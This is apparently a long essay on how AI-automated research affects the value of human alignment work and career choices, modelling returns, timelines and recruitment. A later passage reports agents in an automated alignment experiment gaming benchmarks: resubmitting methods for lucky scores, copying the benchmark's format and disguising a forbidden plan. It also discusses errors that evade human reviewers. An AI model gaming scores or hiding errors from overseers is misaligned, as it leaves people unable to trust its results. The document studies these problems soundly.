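Some people would, by default, put off work on aligning superintelligent AI. They would still study how early AI systems might be misaligned, make those systems trustworthy enough to help with harder problems, and develop better concepts. One commenter pointed out that strategy work is almost entirely thinking, whereas defences against biological attack, for example, take time to build no matter how much thinking goes into them. Alignment research that depends on long experiments may be more like building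 those defences.

### Ord's reply

Toby Ord, a philosopher and Cotton-Barratt's co-author on the 2014 post about fast takeoffs, replied that the argument would work if people knew which topics would later get over 100 times as much work, but he doubted that they could know this. If a topic has a 50% chance of getting 100 times as much later work and a 50% chance of getting almost none, an extra year of work today keeps about 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, which averages to about half.

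| Chance of 100 times as much later work | Value of an extra year today, compared with no later work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 2% |

Ord thought that halving the value often wouldn't change what someone should work on, because a person's value varies so much between topics that their best option in one category may easily be more than twice as good as their best in another. Later AI work is therefore an important factor in the choice, but it doesn't rule topics out. The roughly tenfold fall at 90% confidence would be a much stronger reason to switch, though he thought such confidence was hard to justify.

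He also calculated how a whole field should divide its effort. Let p be the chance that later work doesn't overtake a topic. Under logarithmic returns, x units of effort on that topic are worth p ln x, and one more unit is worth p/x. The best division makes p/x the same for every equally important topic, so effort should be proportional to p. A topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as much effort as one with no such chance, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much, which is still considerably more than a brief first look.

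Ord noted that he had considered only two extremes, almost no later work or an overwhelming amount, and wasn't sure how best to go beyond them. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total amount of work, so the possibilities in between can be included by averaging the reciprocals of the possible totals. Suppose AI work multiplies the total by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, with equal probability, and human and AI work are interchangeable. An extra human year then keeps an average of 28% of its value. Using only the average multiple, 278, would give 0.4%. About 90% of the remaining value comes from the case in which AI adds no work.

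### The disagreement about 90%

Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the post, agreed with Ord's mathematics but doubted parts of the framing, including its treatment of possible later AI work as a discount on the value of current research. He argued that if today's work matters only in futures without timely AI help, researchers should picture those futures and ask what would be useful in them. He expected such futures to look significantly worse, but didn't know whether people today have more or less influence over them. He also thought people might be able to turn some of them into futures where the help does come.

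With a 90% chance of 100 times as much later work, an extra year keeps 11% of its value if work is equally useful in futures with and without AI help. Under the weights from the previous section, it keeps 4% if the futures without AI help have a weight of 0.3 and 21% if they have a weight of 2.

Cotton-Barratt also doubted Ord's limit on confidence. He said people don't always do useful things as soon as they can, but once something is very easy, it can be more than 90% likely that someone will do it. He compared this to people before the industrial revolution predicting that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. AI tools for strategy are also an obvious thing to build, and he expected plenty of demand for them.

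Ord accepted that it was technically correct to condition on futures in which AI advice doesn't come in time. Someone already working on a project can easily imagine such a future, but Ord found this harder to do when choosing between projects. He agreed that changing whether the advice comes could be important, and thought this was easier to see for people who treat its arrival as uncertain.

He still thought it was hard to get above 90%, for three reasons. Outside researchers might not have access to the best tools. People might need the answers early, because new ideas take time to spread. AI systems might also become excellent engineers well before they are good at conceptual or philosophical work.

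I think Ord's reasons are stronger for alignment than for most strategy questions, because the gap between AI systems that can do alignment research and systems that nobody can control without that research could be a few months. By comparison, well over a century passed between the start of the industrial revolution and the Moon landing.

### Adding to human work or multiplying it

An extra year of human work may keep its value even if an enormous amount of AI work arrives in time. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two ways human and AI work could combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, no matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI systems' research, so they get more from the systems when they understand more themselves.

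Let H be the human researcher-years, A the AI work measured in the same unit, and M the factor by which AI multiplies human work. Under logarithmic returns:

- **Additive:** Total value is proportional to ln(H + A), so an extra human year is worth 1/(H + A).
- **Multiplicative:** Total value is proportional to ln(HM), which equals ln H + ln M. An extra human year is worth 1/H, however large M is.

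Suppose people do 10,000 researcher-years, and AI either adds 990,000 or multiplies their work by 100. On the curve where each doubling adds five percentage points:

| Model | Effective total | Chance of success | Value of an extra human year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI work | 10,000 | 27% | 7.2 in a million |
| Additive | 1,000,000 | 60% | 0.07 in a million |
| Multiplicative | 1,000,000 | 60% | 7.2 in a million |

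In the multiplicative model, AI help makes human groundwork more valuable only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. If returns are logarithmic, what people learn today may lead to ten times as much research output later, as the post suggests, but each unit of output does a tenth as much good, so the two effects cancel. If marginal value instead fell as 1/√N, an M of 100 would make an extra human year ten times as valuable.

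Most real work probably lies between the two models. If human judgement (H) and AI labour (A) are separate inputs of equal importance, total value is proportional to ln(√(HA)). An extra human year is then worth 1/(2H), half its value in the multiplicative model.

One commenter on the post could get useful answers from language models only on subjects they already nearly understood, because otherwise they couldn't tell a good answer from a convincing wrong one. Another doubted that the need for such expertise would remain the main obstacle for long. They expected a bigger problem, which was that companies couldn't safely use their most capable models for research at all. In that case, it would be better to work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Progress there would also help other researchers with their problems.

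One commenter objected that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe, so nobody can show that an oversight method keeps it constant while more powerful models do the research. Measuring it would take the basic science that the other commenter wanted to leave until later. The other commenter answered that a safety team only needs to be equally worried by two deployment plans. A company could follow this rule, but it relies on the team worrying about the right things.

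### Which work fits which model

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments, theory and the engineering of particular systems. Experiments are closest to the additive model. AI agents will probably soon be able to find out which training methods raise a score on an alignment benchmark, since this takes almost the same skills as automated capabilities research. A person who spends this year on such experiments may be doing work that agents will easily redo next year.

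Choosing what the benchmark should measure is closer to the multiplicative model, because the choice affects how useful every later experiment is. If the measure is bad, thousands of agents can end up pursuing the wrong thing. Cotton-Barratt groups this choice with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because there's no reliable signal of progress. Humans wouldn't do this work forever. He thinks that if AI systems could do conceptual alignment research well, the problem would be more or less solved, because they could then prepare the other kinds of work too.

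Engineering includes using AI to check training data or monitor a model during training. Doing these checks is additive, while designing a setup in which an AI system can do them reliably is multiplicative.

Unfinished theory might also make later AI research more productive. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that research with no hope of practical results for decades can still guide later AI researchers. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' judgement about what to study. One commenter thought short timelines would still make such work about ten times less useful, because the same hours could go into methods for existing systems, and worried that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas. Another advised putting off projects that are mostly engineering until engineering takes little effort.

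David Demitri Africa, an alignment researcher, draws a similar conclusion for funders. He argues that as research gets cheaper to carry out, returns to senior researchers with good judgement should rise sharply, and that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity. He doesn't expect AI to take over, within 18 months, the job of judging whether a formal definition captures the right concern, but he advises watching for sudden improvements.

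### What automated alignment researchers have done

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that part of the work is already additive. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

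The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after about six hours on average.

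The comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A second comparison is more useful for choosing between the models. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no difference, so expert direction didn't multiply what the agents achieved on this task.

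But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. The two results fit Cotton-Barratt's division, with agents needing little help to raise a score but considerably more to decide which score is worth raising.

In a test closer to what AI companies will need, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet brought it to 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. A weaker model can do much of the measurable alignment work on a stronger one, at least when the two are this close in ability.

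### Whether the help will come in time

AI could speed up capabilities research first and leave little time for alignment to catch up. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to predict which will be automated first by scoring five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, such as how long tasks take and how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. Capabilities research averages 6.45 out of 10 for ease of automation and safety research averages 5.21, with alignment theory lowest at 4.04.

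The scores combine ratings by AI models with the author's own judgements, formed after about a week's thought. Feedback quality accounts for nearly all of the gap, because the other six factors roughly cancel out. Safety's main advantage is that it depends less on computing power, so extra labour helps it more. If dependence on computing power counted twice as much, the gap would shrink from 1.24 points to about 0.14.

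A commenter suggested that capabilities research might slow down once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, because testing whether a new system is better would then take weeks, while many alignment tasks would still take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may instead improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short, but the more dangerous failures may appear only after a model has been working for days.

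In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that research is hard to evaluate in many other sciences too, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem. But the automation of those sciences may come too late, after AI has already automated capabilities research. A commenter on the essay added that capabilities researchers can ultimately check their progress against revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment researchers have to rely on fallible human judgement and may not get a second try.

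The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research concerns capabilities. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

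METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI R&D from continuing to accelerate over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in four steps:

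- Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If better algorithms alone double the pace, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up discovery by a factor of two to three takes four to nine times as much labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still.
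- This suggests that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

A tenfold boost to alignment researchers would help a lot, but faster progress also brings the deadline closer. Suppose a solution would have been needed in six years at the old pace, and doubling the pace cuts this to three. With the headcount and growth rate used earlier, total human effort by the deadline falls from about 11,200 researcher-years to 6,500. AI systems would have to add about 4,750 researcher-years of alignment work to make up the loss, so alignment research over those three years would have to go 2.8 times as fast as it would with people alone.

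If AI makes half of alignment work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the overall speed-up is 1.8 times. Because AI also shortens the deadline, alignment would then get less total effort than if AI had never sped up research. To break even, AI would have to speed up about 70% of the work. In the multiplicative model, the shorter deadline makes an extra human year about 1.7 times as valuable, because people do less work in total.

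### Whether AI labour will go to alignment

AI systems that could do alignment research may spend nearly all their time on capabilities research instead. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes the leading companies as focused on using AI to accelerate capabilities. Benchmarks for this work already exist, and some data companies sell suitable tasks. Safety research has fewer of these, and frmsaul wants researchers to build more so that AI systems improve at safety work as quickly as they do at capabilities work.

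Companies have their own reasons to automate alignment. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents it as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In the additive model, the value of an extra human year depends heavily on how much AI labour goes to alignment. Suppose people do 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work and AI systems do the equivalent of 100,000 across all subjects. If alignment gets 1% of the AI labour, an extra human year is worth 9% less than it would be with no AI labour. At 10% it is worth half as much, and at 50% a sixth as much.

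People outside the AI companies may be able to direct some of the AI research labour. In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one person argued that a research direction is useless as groundwork if the companies' leaders don't respect it, because they will never tell their agents to pursue it. Another replied that anyone can already have a leading model work on their own research, and that this will remain possible as long as at least one company sells access.

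Others thought the companies would keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI could speed up their research. They might also stop selling their best models, either to prevent misuse or because the models were worth more in-house. Outsiders would then have to use older systems, and during rapid progress a model 90 days old could be far behind. This is one of Ord's reasons for doubting that the help will arrive, and it applies most to researchers whose ideas the companies don't share.

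### Whether people can check the results

A large volume of research by AI systems could lower the chance of success if it convinces developers that a dangerous system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. At each step, someone has to combine all the evidence into an overall estimate of the risk.

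Much of this research involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some errors will be unlike any a person would make, such as choosing a file name that reveals to the model that it's being tested. Some correct solutions may also rest on arguments that nobody can follow.

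The agents may also share blind spots, because they have the same weights and training data. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous goal. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If there is a 20% chance that one shared flaw makes all ten useless, the chance that they all miss the goal rises to about 20%, and running a thousand more tests with the same flaw wouldn't help.

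In most sciences, later work would expose an error, but in alignment, developers might deploy an AI system before that happens. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies: training agents on tasks that people can check and hoping that good behaviour carries over to harder ones, or improving the methods people use to supervise the harder tasks. They regard both as unsolved.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by choosing problems with measurable answers, but they still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Monitoring caught the cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents are not good enough at locating such cheating, so people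 still have to check for it.

If checking is the bottleneck, the multiplicative model can apply even though people and AI systems do interchangeable research. Suppose each human researcher-year is enough to check r years of AI work, unchecked work is worthless, and there is more AI work than people can check. The usable total is then H + rH, or H(1 + r), which is the multiplicative model with M equal to 1 + r. An extra human year is again worth 1/H, provided the newcomer can check as much as everyone else. Better methods of checking could be worth far more. With 10,000 human researcher-years, raising r from 10 to 11 across the field would do as much good as about 900 extra years of human work.

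## What this means for choosing a career

In the three-scenario example, an extra year of alignment work raises the chance of success by about 12 in a million if we average over every possible field size, but only by 2 in a million if we assume the field will be its average size. Someone choosing a career has to compare this benefit with what they could achieve elsewhere, so their choice can depend on which figure they use.

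### A break-even comparison

Suppose the alternative is a job in biosecurity, where a year of this person's work would lower the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by 8 in a million. This job looks four times as good as alignment if we use only the average field size, but alignment looks about 1.5 times as good as this job if we use the full distribution of field sizes. The choice of method changes which job looks better whenever a year in the alternative would lower the chance of catastrophe by between 2 and 11.8 in a million.

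An advantage of 1.5 is easy to lose:

| Assumptions about alignment | Value of a year, in a million | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average field size only | 2.0 | Biosecurity |
| Full distribution | 11.8 | Alignment |
| Full distribution, smallest field has a 4% chance | 7.9 | About equal |
| Full distribution, smallest field has a weight of 0.31 | 6.8 | Biosecurity |
| Full distribution, person is 68% as productive as a typical researcher | 8.0 | About equal |
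| Full distribution, 30% of the contribution survives displacement | 3.5 | Biosecurity |

The third row moves the other 6% of probability to the 10,000-year field. The weight of 0.31 is the earlier average for small fields that result from early AI and those that result from neglect.

In general, alignment is the better choice if

g × k × E[w f'(N)] > V

Here g is the person's productivity compared with a typical researcher's, k is the share of their contribution that remains after displacement, and V is the value of a year in the other career. V should also account for fit and displacement. If 30% of the contribution remains in both fields, displacement cancels out and alignment again has the higher value.

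The future size of the biosecurity field is also uncertain, so correcting only the alignment estimate would favour alignment. If the 8 in a million for biosecurity was calculated from that field's average size, it is too low for the same reason as the 2 in a million for alignment. With logarithmic returns and a lognormal range, biosecurity overtakes alignment once the biosecurity field's future size is uncertain by more than a factor of about three in either direction.

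### Personal fit

Because a few people may produce far more than everyone else, g can matter more than anything in the table. People can also learn about their own g before they commit. Suppose someone has an even chance of being twice as productive as a typical alignment researcher or 30% as productive. If they join without finding out which, a year of their work is worth 13.5 in a million on average. If they find out first, and choose biosecurity when the result is bad, the average is 15.8. Over a five-year career, a test that lasts less than about eight months is worth taking even if they produce no useful work during it.

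Trying to enter the field has a cost of its own. MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, models a software engineer in her mid-thirties who has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. Let c be the yearly cost of searching, including lost donations, and B the yearly gain from getting such a job, including its impact. If she makes r applications a year and discounts the future at a rate δ, the search is worth starting when the chance of success per application is above

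p* = cδ/(rB)

Suppose searching costs $120,000 a year, the new job is worth $100,000 a year more than the old one, the discount rate is 25% and she makes 20 applications a year. Then p*, the chance of success per application at which she breaks even, is 1.5%. At that rate she has about a 14% chance of finding a job in six months, so a six-month search can be sensible even though it will fail about six times out of seven.

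Applying for alignment jobs may be bad for the field even when it is sensible for each applicant. People whose searches fail give up some donations or other useful work, and each additional applicant improves the quality of the eventual hires by less than the one before. MacKinlay argues that nobody can tell whether current career advice attracts too many applicants, because the necessary data on success rates and candidates' ability aren't available.

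### Displacing another candidate

The 30% in the table is Hazem's judgment call about displacement. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives reasons not to treat the share of impact that survives displacement as zero. An employer may hire nobody if its first choice says no, and the first choice may be much better than the second. 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested in its early days that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, since someone else would take the job. It later apologised because it feared this had put people off jobs at effective organisations, including its own. It suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

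The gain from hiring the best applicant instead of the runner-up depends on how ability varies. Suppose 300 people apply for one post and the employer can tell who is best. If ability follows an exponential distribution, in which outstanding people are rare and not extreme, the best applicant achieves 6.3 times as much as the average applicant, and the runner-up 5.3 times as much. The gain is the difference between them, which equals one average applicant's work, or 16% of what the best applicant seems to achieve. MacKinlay shows that in this case the gain stays at one average applicant's work however many people apply.

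If ability is heavy-tailed, the gain from hiring the best applicant instead of the runner-up grows as more people apply. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the runner-up achieves on average half as much as the best applicant, so the gain is half of the best applicant's work.

These figures assume that the runner-up leaves the field. If the runner-up instead finds alignment work that is 70% as useful, the surviving share in the exponential case rises from 16% to about 75%. So a candidate should ask where the other finalists are likely to go, as well as how good they are.

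The career implications probably differ for beginners and experienced people. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) says that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that few applicants have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. If an experienced person declines a job, it may go unfilled. A beginner is more likely to be one of many people who could do the job about equally well, at least until new money pays for more jobs and supervisors.

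### Comparing alignment with other problems

A career in alignment can have a large expected value and still be worse than a career in something else. In a 2023 EA Forum discussion of what it would take for AI safety to stop being neglected, one commenter estimated that spending on AI safety was about $300 million in 2022, while spending on catastrophic biological risks was roughly $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality.

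Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to a problem's importance and tractability, divided by the money already going to it. The table shows how much an extra dollar for AI safety is worth compared with one for biosecurity:

| Yearly spending on AI safety | AI safety 10 times as important and tractable | AI safety 100 times as important and tractable |
|---|---|---|
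| $300 million | 33 times | 333 times |
| $1 billion | 10 times | 100 times |
| $10 billion | Equal | 10 times |
| $100 billion | One tenth | Equal |

The commenter thought that in the tenfold case, once spending on AI safety reached $1 billion, a talented person with a moderate advantage in biosecurity should choose that field instead. On these figures, the advantage would have to be tenfold, which is large even if ability varies widely.

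The comparison assumes that biosecurity spending stays the same, and it uses one year's spending in place of the total each problem will eventually receive. It also depends on the factor of 10 or 100, which is a judgment about how likely and how preventable each catastrophe is. On these assumptions, if the factor is 10, the two problems become equally good uses of money when AI safety gets $10 billion a year, about 7% of the $144 billion in Anthropic's charitable fund and employee scheme. Someone who chose alignment in 2022 because it was so neglected has reason to check whether it still is.

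### Research or recruitment

People who enter the field can do research themselves or help others do it. Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the best choice changes over time. Specific research done decades early may address the wrong risk, use the wrong approach or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness and thought it could plausibly make early research less than a tenth as valuable as later research.

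Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Changing a movement's direction does more good before the movement has gone far the wrong way. Early training is useful for more years, and early recruits can find further recruits. Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

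Ord concluded that career advice might shift over the decades from building the movement and setting its direction, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. The movement would still need some early research to show that the risk was credible and to attract academics. But when Ord was writing, the median estimate in a survey of experts was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With a deadline that may be a few years away, the same reasoning favours much more technical work, because researchers can see the problems more clearly and efforts to grow the field have less time to produce results.

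Cotton-Barratt turned the argument for growth into a second model in 2015. The first had assumed that extra work today doesn't change how much other people do later. The second assumes that all later work grows in proportion to the work already done:

- If past work on a problem comes to h, one more unit raises it by a fraction 1/h.
- Exponential growth carries this forward, so the final total is also larger by 1/h.
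- Under logarithmic returns, the same percentage increase adds the same amount to the chance of success, however large the total.
- The value of an extra unit is therefore proportional to p/h, where p is the probability of facing the problem.

Cotton-Barratt's second model also compared early AI with later AI, using the same median of 0.22 for the ratio of their probabilities, early to later. The median estimate for the ratio of past work, later to early, was 3. Multiplying the two gives 0.66, so work aimed at later AI came out about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. The first model had favoured early AI by a factor of three. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. If AI is now equally likely to arrive in either period and the median for past work still holds, the second model also favours early AI by a factor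 of three.

In this model, the estimate needs no correction for uncertainty about the field's size, because a newcomer enlarges the field by the same percentage however big it gets. The technical researchers included in the count will have done about 3,800 researcher-years of work by the end of 2026. If each doubling of total work adds five percentage points to the chance of success, an extra researcher-year today adds 19 in a million, whatever the final total. Without the newcomer's effect on growth, it adds 15 in a million if the total reaches 4,700 researcher-years and 1.5 in a million if it reaches 49,500.

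So growth matters a great deal if the deadline is far off, but hardly at all if it is near. The full effect is implausible, since AI products, public alarm and company money now drive much of the field's growth. But with a final total of 49,500, even a tenth of the effect would more than double what an extra year today adds, from one researcher-year to 2.2.

Funders face a similar choice between using resources and letting them grow. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer advised funders to spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. They thought funders were spending at most 3%. Their alternative model separates capacity that grows, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work that helps at once but soon loses its value. In that model, the share of this capacity used each year is initially no more than about 3% if the median date for advanced AI is 2040 or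 later, and 5–10% if it is 2030.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They were based on the assumption that about $4 billion was available, and Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest flaw was its weak treatment of other people's research. Companies, academics and AI systems now do much of that research.

### How good recruitment has to be

We can estimate how many people a recruiter needs to bring in for a year of recruitment to be better than a year of research. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 3, 8 or 15 years away, and the field does 4,700, 12,800 or 49,500 researcher-years of work by then, as projected earlier. A recruit who starts useful work in a year's time then contributes 2, 7 or 14 researcher-years, or 7.7 on average. But the longest contributions come in the largest fields, where each year is worth least. If we weight each year by 1/N, where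 N is the field's total researcher-years, a recruit is worth about four years of the recruiter's own research. A year of recruitment is therefore better than a year of research if it adds more than a quarter of a researcher who is as productive as the recruiter and would not otherwise have joined.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, may be far above this level. 80,000 Hours reports that its courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If we assume the courses raised each of those people's chances of joining by about 10 percentage points, BlueDot added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or almost three per staff-year with seven staff over five years. If the increase was only 1 point, the result would be about 0.3 careers per staff-year, barely above break-even. Not all of those jobs are in technical alignment,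 either.

The largest survey on the subject also suggests that recruitment works. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which Coefficient Giving asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. Most of them already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Among their top four influences, 60% named, without prompting, a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%).

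The survey overstates the effect to an unknown degree. Some respondents came through the programmes themselves, and the funder asked the questions. The survey mostly covered people who had already chosen this kind of work, so it can't show how many others attended the same groups and chose other work. Respondents who named an influence might also have made the same choice without it. Bergal points out the first two problems and adds that the results mainly reflect the years from 2020 to 2022.

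Bergal nevertheless thinks that many of the latest hires at large safety organisations could do more good by founding or joining groups that build up the field. Recent hiring supports the claim that people who can do this work are scarce. 80,000 Hours reports that one policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. Two training organisations estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, compared with about 300 in other roles. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving have an interest in believing that recruitment works, but less reason to invent a shortage of people to do it.

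A commenter on Bergal's post objected that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Someone replied that the field has its impact mostly by helping people understand the situation, and very little through research. If so, recruitment may still be worthwhile, but recruiters should look for different people. The same person also doubted that the objection holds for research, arguing that newcomers don't need five years of experience to contribute.

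In the additive model of AI research, newcomers' work is the easiest to replace, so the worry that they will fall behind AI systems is serious. Recruiters should then look for people who can manage projects, judge research or start useful work almost immediately. Recruiting more beginners to compete for the same junior posts adds little to N.

### Starting now or training first

Training makes a person more productive but uses up time before advanced AI arrives. In a worked example on the EA Forum, a person can start work in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. The degree makes them 40% more useful each year, and its effect disappears after 2036. If advanced AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would be equally good, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the usefulness.

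But nobody knows when AI will arrive, and the decisions that matter most may come before or after it does. The example therefore spreads those decisions over several periods, then multiplies each share by the leverage of work in that period:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Value without the degree | Value with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 0 |
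| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 60% | | 90 | 63 |

The remaining 40% of decisions come after 2036, when the degree makes no difference. If every period had a leverage of 1, getting the degree would be slightly better, by 63 to 60. With three times the leverage before 2029, it is clearly worse, and the degree would have to double the person's usefulness to make the two options equal.

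The author took the leverage of 3 from a survey on a slightly different question and warned that it could be completely wrong. The returns curve gives it some support, since an extra year is worth 2.7 times as much in a field of 4,700 researcher-years as in one of 12,800. The conclusion also doesn't require a leverage as high as 3, because the degree is the worse choice at anything above 1.2.

Training looks better for someone who can't yet do much. If a person could do only a third of a typical researcher's work today, and two years of training would bring them to the typical level, their usefulness would triple, and training is the better choice on the figures in the table. A six-month programme that achieves most of that improvement would be better still. Someone who is already productive should usually start work and learn on the job.

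The same method applies to slow projects. Suppose a book needs five years to have any effect, and there is a one-in-five chance that advanced AI arrives first. The book keeps 80% of its value if all futures count equally, and 57% if work is worth three times as much in futures where AI arrives within those five years. Both reductions are smaller than the gap between many people's best and second-best projects, so an uncertain deadline doesn't rule out slow work for someone unusually good at it.

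### Choosing a problem

Even in a large field, a newcomer can sometimes find a problem that few others work on. Suppose two problems in the field are equally important. Other people will certainly spend 10,000 researcher-years on the first, while the second has an even chance of getting 10,000 or only 500. If returns are logarithmic, an extra year on the second problem is worth about ten times as much, so the second would be the better choice even if it were only a fifth as important.

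Problems that customers notice, or that AI agents can work on by raising a score, are likely to attract plenty of later effort. A newcomer's best options are problems that have neither advantage and would still matter if nobody else worked on them. But a problem can also be unpopular because it is unimportant or because nobody has found a way to make progress on it. Before choosing one, the newcomer should be able to explain why others avoid it and what a year of work could achieve.

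If the deadline is near, researchers may also have to guess what the system will look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested that work aimed at early AI could assume a particular kind of system, so that people solve at least some cases in time. Today that might mean working on methods that only apply to language models. With more time, a more general approach might be better.

### Revising the choice

Growth in the field isn't automatically a reason to leave. The value of an extra year depends on the expected final total, which already includes the growth that people foresee. If a researcher expected headcount to rise 21% in a year and it does, their estimate shouldn't change. It should change if the field suddenly doubles or if most current research turns out to be irrelevant.

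The expected value of alignment work also changes as time passes without advanced AI. Suppose deadlines of 3, 8 and 15 years were equally likely, and the first one passes. That rules out the smallest field, so the expected value of an extra year of work falls by just over half. Someone who chose alignment mainly because of the early deadline should then compare it with other careers again. Recruitment or a slower project may also have become the better way for them to help.

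Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), sees this as a reason to prepare for early AI first, because people who turn out to have more time can make a new plan, while those who prepared for late AI would have no time to switch if it came early. The exception is work that can't be hurried, such as building a community. Forethought gives similar examples, including outreach to school pupils, support for politicians at the start of their careers and the growth of safety research in China. If everyone waited to see whether AI came early, this work would start years late.

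### Advice for one person and for a community

One person's work barely changes the total, so they can take everyone else's plans as given and choose the work where one more person adds the most value. A community can't reason this way about all its members at once. Suppose early and late AI are equally likely and need different preparations. Suppose also that other people will do 1,000 researcher-years of work for early AI and 2,000 for late AI, and the community has another 3,000 to divide between the two.

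| How the community divides its work | Total for early AI | Total for late AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added yet | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| All 3,000 to early AI | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 to early AI and 1,000 to late AI | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The first community member to choose does twice as much good by preparing for early AI as for late AI. If all the others follow the same advice, the last ones would have done twice as much good by preparing for late AI. Under logarithmic returns, the community does best when total effort is the same for early and late AI. If early AI were twice as likely as late AI, it should get twice as much total effort, following Ord's rule for dividing effort between topics.

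An adviser who speaks to thousands of people can affect how the whole community divides its effort. Advice to prepare for early AI may therefore be wrong to give to all of them, even if it would suit each person individually. Cotton-Barratt likewise favoured a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late AI over a single strategy for both.

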